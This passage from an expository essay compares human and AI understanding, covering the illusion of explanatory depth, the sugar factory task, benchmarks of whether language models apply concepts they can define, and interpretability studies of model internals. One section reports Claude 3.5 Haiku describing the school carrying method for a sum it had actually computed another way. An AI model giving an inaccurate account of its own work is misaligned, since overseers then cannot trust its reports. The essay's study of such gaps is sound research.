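3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked.
4. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion. Later researchers reported it in experts as well as novices. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) extended the work to children, with 48 in each of three school grades.

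A fall in someone's rating shows that they have changed their mind, but not how much they knew in the first place. A psychologist at the University of Liverpool tested knowledge directly by asking 81 people to draw the missing pedals, chain and parts of the frame on a sketch of a bicycle. Only mistakes that would seriously impair a real bicycle counted, such as a chain looped around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. At least one such mistake appeared in 44% of the drawings. When people chose from four pictures instead, 40% still got at least one part wrong, so poor drawing was not the main reason for the mistakes.

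Most of these people rarely or never cycled, but nearly all such people in the research had learned to ride. Cycling experts did much better. Only 9% of the 68 experts made a mistake in their drawings. Regular riding didn't seem to explain the difference, because non-experts who cycled at least once a month did about as badly as the other non-experts. So people can ride well for years without learning which parts the chain connects.

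In a further experiment, 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they drew, and only 16% made a mistake. People may not bother to remember what they can easily see when they need it. A test of memory alone can therefore underestimate how well someone would cope with a bicycle in front of them. But copying the position of a chain doesn't require knowing what the chain is for, so the better drawings don't show that these people understood bicycles better.

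The bicycle research is better evidence that people know little than that being tested makes them realize it. Among the first 81 people, the average self-rating fell only from 4.6 to 4.5 out of 7, which could easily be chance. People who rated themselves higher tended to make fewer mistakes, though the correlation was weak.

It is also unclear what a high rating means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want to know what to press, not how short-range radio waves work. A participant who gives herself a six for can openers may similarly be rating how well she can use one.

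*Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies showing that explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of their understanding of something unrelated. This challenges researchers' assumption that ratings fall because trying to explain a zip reveals the gaps in what you know about zips. An unsuccessful attempt may instead make people more modest in general, in which case the size of the fall is a poor measure of what they know about zips.

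How much people overestimate themselves also depends on the subject. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, and over 70% said the same of healthy nutrition. Participants then had to pick the scientifically accepted definition and explanation from three options each. At least 63% could do this for nutrition, but only about 41% for climate change. Picking the right explanation from a list is easier than producing one.

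In *Folkscience* (2003), Keil argued that people manage despite the gaps in their understanding because they have a rough framework of expectations about how things work and rely on others who know more to fill it in. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2012), he added that scientists may not be so different from other people. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists overestimate how deeply they understand their subjects.

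This makes it harder to use shallow explanations to distinguish people from machines. If a program correctly describes a bicycle's parts but cannot explain why a chain around both wheels would fail, it may not understand bicycles, but by the same standard many bicycle owners do not understand them either.

### The sugar factory

People can also learn to do something without being able to describe how it works. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied this with computer simulations. In the best-known simulation, the participant manages a sugar factory and chooses how many workers to employ each turn to try to keep production at a target, usually 9,000 tons.

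The participants don't know the rule that determines production. Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, write it as

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + ε

Here Pₜ is the production on this turn in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and Pₜ₋₁ is the production on the previous turn. The last term, ε, is −1, 0 or 1 at random. The program adjusts any result below 1 or above 12 to keep production within that range.

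Suppose the factory has just produced 6,000 tons and ε is zero. The manager wants 9,000 tons and employs 900 workers. Production is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons, which is too much. If the manager then cuts the workforce to 600, production is 2 × 6 − 12 = 0, which the program raises to 1, or 1,000 tons. If the manager keeps 900 workers instead, production alternates between 6,000 and 12,000 tons.

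Someone who knew the rule would start with 800 workers and get 2 × 8 − 6 = 10, or 10,000 tons. Employing 1,000 workers on the next turn would keep production there, since 2 × 10 − 10 = 10. The researchers count anything within 1,000 tons of the target as a hit, because the random term makes perfect control impossible.

Berry and Broadbent reported that practice made people better at controlling their simulated systems but no better at answering questions about them. A typical question about the factory describes the situation above, with 600 workers and 6,000 tons, and asks what will happen if the next workforce is 900. Spoken instruction improved people's answers but not their control. Their control improved when they received instruction and also talked aloud as they worked, but talking aloud had no effect without instruction.

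Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, repeated the sugar factory experiment with 38 students in Bonn. The students hit the target on about eight of their first 30 turns and nine of the next 30, compared with about four if they had chosen the workforce at random. They answered an average of five out of 12 questions correctly, when guessing would have given at most three. They had learned a little about both controlling the factory and answering questions about it, so they were not expert managers who couldn't explain their success.

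Many psychologists took the earlier results as a sign of two competing kinds of learning, one conscious and one unconscious, because the better controllers seemed to give worse answers. Buchner and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 levels of production and 12 possible workforces, which makes 144 combinations, and the questions can be about any of them. Someone who reaches the target and stays there sees the same few combinations repeatedly, while someone who struggles sees many more.

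Their results partly support this. In the second set of turns, students who had seen more combinations hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and answered more questions correctly (0.37). The correlation between hitting the target and answering questions correctly was −0.10, too small to distinguish from chance. In Berry and Broadbent's original experiments, nine of the ten correlations between these two measures were negative, but only one was clearly so.

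Buchner and colleagues tested another 81 students, half of whom had to reach a new target in each of three rounds. As expected, these students saw more combinations than the others did, but contrary to the prediction, they answered fewer questions correctly, about eight out of 24 against nearly ten. The sugar factory experiments are therefore good evidence that controlling a system and describing it can be almost unrelated, but weak evidence that one interferes with the other.

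Fum and Stocco explain how people might control the factory without knowing its rule. They wrote a program that chose among a few simple strategies, such as repeating the last choice if it worked, or increasing the workforce when production was too low. The program gradually shifted toward the strategies that succeeded more often, and its scores were close to people's. In one comparison, people with a target of 9,000 tons scored 7.3 hits in the first phase and 9.3 in the second, while the program scored 7.0 and 8.8.

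People also learned something they could transfer to a new target. Those who switched from 9,000 to 3,000 tons averaged 12.8 hits in the second phase, nearly as many as the 13.2 averaged by those who had aimed for 3,000 tons throughout. Memories of how to reach 9,000 tons would have helped very little, but a preference for strategies that generally work could have helped. So even success with a new target doesn't show that a person knows how the factory works. Fum and Stocco also describe an earlier experiment by Berry in which people who watched someone else run the factory before trying it themselves did no better than beginners.

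A questionnaire may also miss knowledge that people could express in another way. *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* (1997) discusses how hard it is to establish whether knowledge gained from such tasks is explicit. The gap between controlling the factory and describing it should also disappear in anyone who learns the task thoroughly. Buchner and colleagues, citing Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989), note that with enough experience a person might work out a rule comparable to the equation. That person could then run the factory and answer any question about it.

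### What exam results tell us about people

The claim that explaining, predicting and controlling go together seems roughly right for experts in their own field. Physicists who recognise the principle behind a problem can usually say when it applies and what it implies, and someone who discovers the factory's equation can both predict production and control it. The evidence is indirect, because none of these researchers measured all three abilities in the same experts. The abilities may also go together partly because experts have usually spent years practising each of them. A physicist, for example, has solved problems, run experiments and explained the results to other people.

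For everyone else, the claim is much less reliable. Students with top grades can choose the wrong approach to a problem about a falling block, people who ride bicycles may not know where the chain goes, and novice factory managers can get better at controlling a factory without getting better at answering questions about it. A high score on one kind of question is good evidence that a person can answer more questions of that kind, but how much it shows about their other abilities depends on how people usually get that score.

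The warning about GPT-4's bar exam score therefore applies to some people too. Someone who has spent six weeks memorising past papers may get the same score as a law graduate who has also written briefs and argued about unfamiliar cases, and an examiner who knows only their scores can't tell them apart.

Language models may explain an idea correctly and then fail to use it. Students who earn A's do this too, so the gap between explaining and using an idea can't by itself distinguish models from people. To compare them, researchers would have to give both the same tasks and measure how often the gap appears and how large it is.

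Better exams would test the abilities separately. For the block and the spring, an examiner could ask how far the spring compresses, why the two forces are not equal at the lowest point, and what would happen if the block fell from twice as high. The last question needs no arithmetic, and the A student's equation would have given the wrong answer to it.

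## Tests of whether AI models can use what they can explain

Researchers test whether a language model can use what it explains by giving it two related tasks, such as defining a kind of poem and then completing one. They count how often it gets the definition right but the poem wrong.

### Why a short exam can work

An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet examiners take a good mark as a sign that the student understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a single question can expose the misunderstanding.

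Their formal version starts with X, the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of strings, S, with this property:

if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

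In other words, a person who is right about everything in S is right about the whole concept. Here is a simplified version for haikus:

| Interpretation | The definition "5-7-5" | A poem with 5-7-5 | A poem with 5-8-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A person who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model with potemkin understanding | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If people only ever have one of the first two interpretations, anyone who gets the definition right will also judge the poems correctly, which makes the definition a keystone. The model in the last row gets the definition right and both poems wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. An exam built around people's mistakes is a valid test for models if they interpret concepts in the same ways as people, but it may fail otherwise.

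The logic is sound, but it depends on finding questions that are keystones for people. Mancoridis and colleagues use definitions, but these can fail as keystones, as with the physics students who could state Newton's third law and still got the question about the truck and the car wrong. The formal set-up also does not allow for slips. Each interpretation gives every string one fixed answer, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line does not, strictly speaking, have the correct interpretation of a haiku.

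### Define, classify, generate, edit

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. For each concept, a model had four tasks:

1. Define the concept.
2. Classify examples, by saying whether each one is a true instance of it.
3. Generate an example that meets extra constraints, such as a piece of writing about friendship that uses the word "gravity".
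4. Edit an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance.

In one item, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they do not.

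The models defined 94.2% of the concepts correctly. The table shows how often they then made errors on those concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rates they published so that a model guessing "yes" or "no" at random would have an error rate of 100%. The table gives the rates before doubling.

| Model | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
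| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

These are high error rates for models that had just given the right definitions. A critic might say that a definition alone is too easy a test, so Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated a stricter one, in which a model had to make correct classifications as well to pass. Models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, since someone who is right 95% of the time would do it only about 60% of the time.

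The errors also vary by subject in ways that are hard to explain as failures to understand a concept. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 failed every generation task but classified 82% of examples correctly. The generation tasks often included extra demands, such as making every number in a payoff table different, and a model could fail to meet one of these while still understanding the concept. With psychological biases, Claude 3.5 made no errors in generating or editing examples but misclassified 31% of them. Those examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists, so some of Claude's errors may be reasonable disagreements about what a stranger was thinking.

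Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the same items. They give examples of errors that they think nobody who had the concept would make, and the rhyme example is fairly convincing. But it isn't clear how often people who can define a slant rhyme or a mixed-strategy equilibrium would misjudge an example, and without that number we can't say how much larger the gap between defining and applying a concept is in models.

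### When a model disagrees with itself

A model could fail because it has a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or because it applies the concept inconsistently. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write true and false examples of each concept and then, in a separate query, to say whether each one was a true example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 about 31%. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering, did so at most 2% of the time.

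In another procedure, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, and answered them. It then graded those answers, along with versions in which it had inserted a subtle mistake. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini did slightly worse than average. Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve of its own wrong answers. But they told the grader to reject any answer that was not "completely correct", including its reasoning, so a model that marked down a right answer for a clumsy step would count as misunderstanding the concept.

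All of these models date from early 2025 or before. A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten mostly newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. It repeated the check on self-agreement with 491 concepts from existing tests, but not the define-and-use tasks. On average, the models contradicted themselves about 6% of the time when they had written a true example and about 17% when they had written a false one. These rates average 11%, the same as in 2025. The concepts were different, so the models may still have improved, but the result gives little reason to think that the problem had gone away.

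Consistency is also a poor sign that a model is right, since the person who believes haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would pass every consistency check. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more consistent models more often repeated clinical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

### Changing familiar problems

A model may answer a well-known problem correctly because the problem, or something very like it, was in its training text. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail so that the correct answer is different. In a standard test of whether children can track other people's beliefs, someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 experiment in which Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed the original version but often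 answered the new one as if the bag were opaque.

A later study by Pi and colleagues found that many such errors arose because the models failed to infer that the person could see the popcorn through the transparent bag, rather than because they had memorised the story, as it first appeared. When the researchers spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see, many of the errors disappeared. The models could often work out what someone would believe once they knew what that person could see. So a wrong answer to an altered problem may not show which step the model got wrong.

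Changes that should make no difference can affect models' scores. In 2024, Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reported on a study of 11 language models in which reordering the answers to multiple-choice questions could change how well the models did. Mancoridis and Hitzig gave newer models a harder task, asking each to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then to solve its own version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 0.79 and the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.2 may have solved the questions badly or rewritten them badly, for instance by leaving the original right answer in place.

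The most careful attempt to separate knowing a rule from applying it is by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*. They began with 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks and used GPT-5.4 to label how much application each one required. The levels are easiest to see with a pendulum:

- Recall: does the mass of the bob affect the period?
- Explicit application: a question describes a small swing, says that the small-swing formula applies, and gives the length.
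- Judging a condition: a bob starts 60 degrees from the vertical, and the student has to notice that the formula no longer fits.
- Choosing between rules: a weight hangs from a spring, and the student has to decide whether the pendulum's rule or the spring's governs its motion.

About 61% of the questions required only recall, so a model could do well on these exams without applying much of what it knew. Harder questions usually require more knowledge too, so it is hard to tell why a model fails them. Kim and colleagues therefore listed the rules behind each question in a set and had GPT-5.5 write new questions that required more application but no additional rules. Automated checks and human reviewers reduced 1,964 candidate questions to 287.

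The researchers then tested eight models. For three Korean models, the share of failures that came from misapplying knowledge rather than lacking it rose from 37.3% on the original questions to 76.9% on the rewritten ones. Failures persisted even when they supplied the relevant knowledge. This persistence is better evidence of a gap between knowing and using than the potemkin results, because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the model didn't know the rule.

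The way they chose the questions exaggerates how often models fail, though. They began with questions that at least two of the three Korean models had answered wrongly, and kept a rewritten question only if a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong. This filter favours hard questions, but also ambiguous ones and those with a mistaken official answer, since models tend to "fail" those too. Human reviewers should have caught many of these. The results are much less useful for estimating how often a model would make mistakes on ordinary questions than for seeing what kind it makes.

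### What if smartphones had never caught on?

The what-if questions that Barman and colleagues proposed are easy to score when they concern a pendulum. An answer to "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" is harder to score because several answers could be reasonable.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, built a benchmark called WhatIfBench from questions of this kind. They gathered 611 candidates from sites such as xkcd's *What If*, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, AlternateHistory and Quora, and kept 220 after review. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 cross between the two. The scoring works like this:

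1. GPT-5.4 splits an answer into separate claims and maps which ones the answer presents as causes of others.
2. It checks whether the answer's wording clearly supports each causal link. The share of supported links is the process score.
3. It also marks the answer from one to ten against a list written for that question, which covers matters such as the main mechanisms and whether the answer stays within the premise.
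4. The final score is the average of the process score and the marks against the list, both out of 100.

An answer about a world without smartphones might say that fewer people would use the internet away from home, so ride-hailing companies would struggle and taxi firms would keep more of their customers. If the answer then described passengers booking those taxis with a phone app, it would contradict the premise.

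GPT-5.5 scored highest on WhatIfBench, at 64.6, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 55.1, Qwen3-Max at 52.3 and GLM-5.1 at 52.0. All six models scored between about 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older benchmark with short what-if questions and fixed answers. On WhatIfBench, they generally supported their causal links better in science than in history and society. Wang and colleagues also sorted the weaker answers by type of failure. The most common for every model was a causal gap, where the answer named a plausible consequence but left out the steps leading to it. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weaker answers and 70% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Only 15% of GPT-5.5's weaker answers drifted from the premise, compared with 30% to 39% for the other models.

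No human score is available for comparison, and several features of the scoring lower the numbers, so 64.6 is not necessarily a bare pass. Models were told to answer "carefully and directly", but the judge had to reject any link that an answer left implicit, and people often leave obvious steps out of explanations. Human checkers also accepted only about 89–92% of the links that GPT-5.4 had extracted, so models may have lost marks for links that their answers never contained.

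Wang and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true. An expert's terse answer could score below a fluent answer full of clearly stated mistakes on this half of the test, although the marks for mechanisms and constraints should help the expert.

The ranking looks fairly reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order when it replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, and the final scores correlated well with human judgments (0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human judges). Answers that only restated the question scored about 6. WhatIfBench can therefore show that GPT-5.5 explains hypothetical consequences more fully than GLM-5.1, but it can't show that either falls short of what a person would write.

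### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what they say on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who is tired may lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Some of the models' failures may also be failures of performance. For example, GPT-4o's "soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the lines before and after it. The model may have matched the word to the wrong pair of lines despite having a correct concept of the ABAB scheme. It also works with text tokens, which don't spell out how words sound.

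The distinction is fair, but someone could use it to excuse any failure. A reasonable way to limit it is to remove the suspected obstacle without giving away the answer and see whether the error disappears. Spelling out what a transparent bag reveals removed many of the errors about beliefs, which suggests that the models could already reason about beliefs. Supplying the knowledge needed for Kim's questions left many errors in place, so lack of knowledge can't explain those errors.

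*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) describes a test in which models had to discover how signals behave in the video game Minecraft and use what they learned to build working circuits. A hint about what to look for, such as how quickly a signal fades, roughly doubled every model's success rate, but a gap of 36 to 57 percentage points remained. Poor spatial reasoning, faulty code or losing track of a long task could explain that gap. A model that builds a broken circuit may therefore understand the signals but have trouble with the building.

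How researchers set up a task can matter as much as which model they use. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models described a good strategy for competing in a simulated market and then had to carry it out. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but acted correctly only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better. Under one of the five conditions, it described a correct strategy 26% of the time and acted correctly equally often, but not always in the same attempts. In about 15% of cases under that condition, it described the right strategy and then did something else.

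The set-up can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent what AI systems can do, tried to work out how much each of nine factors lowers measured scores on one coding benchmark. It could measure only three directly and had to estimate the other six. Even that much information isn't available for most benchmarks, so when a paper reports that "AI can't" do something, it is often hard to tell how much of the result is due to the model and how much to the testing.

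### Reading a pass or a failure

A single failure shows only that a model couldn't do a task under certain conditions. Failures become evidence of a missing concept when they follow a pattern, such as when the model gets the standard version right and every altered version wrong, and when removing other obstacles doesn't help. Even then, the result applies only to the model that was tested. Developers release new models every few months, so the error rates in the potemkin table may be a poor guide to current ones. The argument about exams will stay relevant for longer, because it applies to any system whose mistakes differ from ours.

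Solving new, altered problems is good evidence that a model hasn't simply memorised the originals. The evidence is weaker if the test has been public for a while. Mancoridis and colleagues put their items online, so a later model with a perfect score might have seen the answers in training. What a pass shows also depends on how the problems were altered. The student who memorised the pendulum formula might pass a test that changed only the pendulum's length, but would probably get springs wrong.

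*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) counts an explanation as grounded only if its causal claims correctly predict what happens when someone acts on them. If a model's explanation for a slow program is that it reads the same file repeatedly, someone can test this by storing the file in memory and seeing whether the program speeds up. A fluent explanation that fails this kind of test is of little use, whether it came from a model or a person.

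But a correct prediction doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model might have traced how the program runs, or learned that repeated file reads are a common answer to questions about slow programs. Similarly, GPT-4o could have written "soft" because it attended to the wrong lines, because it lacked information about sounds, or because it had an idea of rhyme that no person has. More questions can make some of these explanations less likely, but different processes can produce the same answers on any finite test, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

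## Evidence from inside AI models

Researchers can record every number that a neural network computes on the way to an answer, repeat the calculation and change any part of it, which nobody can do with a living brain. But a record of several billion multiplications explains very little by itself, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, spend much of their time looking for the few parts of the calculation that matter. Each method they use can give misleading results.

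### How to read a network

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) collects evidence that models use directions in this space, called features, to represent people, places and properties. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active when the model processed text about the bridge in various languages or a picture of it, and it reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This kind of intervention shows that a feature affects what the model writes, which its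 activity alone would not show.

Features are hard to find because they far outnumber a model's neurons. They overlap, so a single neuron may take part in dozens of features. To separate them, researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's list of numbers from a few entries in a much larger set. Many entries match things people have words for. But as Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge, an autoencoder may split one feature into several, pick up statistical accidents or find entries that fail on unfamiliar text. Someone also has to decide from examples what each entry stands for, and may get it wrong.

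A probe is a simpler tool. It is a formula, usually a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, that a researcher fits to predict something of interest, such as a planet's distance from the sun. If the predictions are good, the network contains that information, but it may not use it.

Researchers have to intervene in a network to find out what it uses to produce its answers. They can set the outputs of some neurons to zero and see whether the answers get worse, but this can miss parts that have backups. When GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", some components copy the name "Mary" into the answer, and if researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers take over. A fall in accuracy can also be hard to interpret, because almost any damage might cause one. Patching is more informative. Researchers copy part of the network's internal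 state as it processes one question, insert it as the network processes another, and predict the exact answer that should result.

An attribution graph shows how a model gets from a question to an answer. Researchers train a replacement for parts of the model, made of units called features that each tend to represent one thing, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The full graph has millions of links, so they keep only those that account for most of the result. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the replacement only approximates the model, and that what it can't reproduce goes into "error" terms that nobody can interpret. Each graph also covers only one question.

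### A network that stopped memorising

One of the first clear results came from very small networks. In 2022, Power and colleagues described networks that learned modular addition from a table of examples. At first, such a network seemed only to memorise the examples. Then a researcher left the training running during a holiday and returned to find that the network could also answer questions outside its training examples. Beckmann and Queloz note that networks usually become simpler inside during this change, by measures such as minimum description length.

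In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained to add numbers modulo 113 represents them as angles on circles and adds the angles. Consecutive numbers are about 3.19 degrees apart, so 60 sits at 191.2 degrees and 70 at 223.0. They add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network doesn't need to divide by 113 to get the remainder.

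Reading the answer off the circle is harder, because 16 and 18 are so close to 17. The network therefore uses several circles and gives each possible answer, c, a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(360° × k(a + b − c)/113)

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and k is how many places apart a circle puts consecutive numbers. When k is 1, the right answer, 17, scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. When k is 40, the neighbours score about −0.61, but 65 scores 0.998. On the circle where k is 1, 65 scores −0.89. With enough circles, only 17 scores well on all of them.

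This is strong evidence that training on examples can lead a network to replace memorised cases with a rule. A test score would have shown that the network could handle new sums, but not how it did so. The rule is narrow, though. A pupil who understands remainders can immediately switch from dividing by 113 to dividing by 1,009, but this network's circles have no positions for numbers above 112.

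### One adder for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) looks inside Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model with about eight billion weights, trained on all kinds of text, as it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier research had shown that the model arranges the months in a circle of twelve and the weekdays in a circle of seven. To answer the question, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later turns 14 into February, instead of starting at August and moving six places round the circle.

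The evidence comes mainly from patching. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they patched from month questions into ordinary sums, the model gave the expected total in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, and it never gave a month. Two questions with the answer March, one adding up to 3 and the other to 15, produced different numbers, so at that stage the model had not yet converted the total into a month.

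The adder also uses circles, but with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 places, which suit ordinary decimal numbers better than months. On the circle with five places, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with 20 places separates them. The circle with two places records only whether the total is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that track this, the model became more likely to give an answer just above or below the right one.

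The researchers traced the adder to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching these off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of the same kind in that layer reduced it only to 86%. By their threshold, questions about months depend on only 16 of the 28 neurons, and questions about weekdays on 15.

On Kitcher's view, a pattern of reasoning explains more if it covers more cases, and this adder covers numbers, months, weekdays and hours. The adder is better evidence of a general method than a high score on questions about months, which the model could have achieved by memorising the answer for every pair of month and offset. The experiment also shows that an examiner who saw only a wrong answer might mistakenly conclude that the model couldn't add. When the offset was no more than a year, Llama answered 82% of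 the month questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. But patching showed that even for questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the right total 63% of the time. In that example, it then failed to convert 30 into June.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions about adding, so the model may handle questions like "four months before July" differently. They didn't work out how the model converts totals into months. When they adjusted the circles directly, they had to exaggerate them tenfold to change the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answers.

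### A sum and a diagnosis

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds in a less orderly way. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to trace how it calculates 36 + 59. One route uses remembered sums to estimate that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within five of the right answer for the two routes together to give 95.

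When someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. Its false account doesn't show that the sum was a fluke, since people can also control a simulated factory without being able to say how. The model also relied on rough estimates, but Queloz and Beckmann argue that a crude step doesn't necessarily make the whole process crude, because the steps can correct one another. That seems right for sums of this size. It may not hold for much longer numbers, for which the model has fewer remembered sums to draw on.

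In the same research, Lindsey and colleagues gave the model a medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right side of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if they could choose only one. The model's first choice was visual disturbances, and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the researchers had not mentioned in the question.

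The graph showed that the model reached these answers through a diagnosis, though it could have relied on words that often appear together in medical texts. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia and, apparently more weakly, for a rival diagnosis of gallbladder or bile duct disease. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis.

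This is good evidence that the model connected the symptoms through a disease, as a doctor would. It is weaker evidence that the model understands the disease, because a student who had memorised a list of symptoms for each condition could make the same connections without knowing why preeclampsia raises blood pressure. To find out whether the model knows why, researchers would have to ask it about causes and treatments and trace those answers too. The graph also covers only one description of one patient, and "the preeclampsia feature" is a group of features that the researchers combined because they play similar roles.

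### Accurate orbits without a law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned the law that governs their motion. They simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Even a hundred steps ahead, the network's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had stayed still.

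They didn't look for the law in the network's internal numbers, because a probe might find information that the network never uses. They tested what it learned from a few new examples. The idea is easiest to see with another of their experiments, in which a walker moves left and right between five positions, starting at the first. "Right, right" and "right, right, right, left" both end at the third position. Vafa and colleagues assigned a random 0 or 1 to each position, showed a trained network some sequences with these labels, and asked it to label others. A network that keeps track of the walker should do two things:

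- give the same label to sequences that end at the same position;
- give different labels, across many such trials, to sequences that end at different positions.

Both scores are 1 for a perfect network and 0 for an uninformative one. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 on the first and 0.68 on the second, although it had always predicted legal moves.

For the planets, the equivalent of the walker's position is their masses, relative positions and velocities, which together determine how they move next under Newton's laws. The researchers trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets that depended on these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

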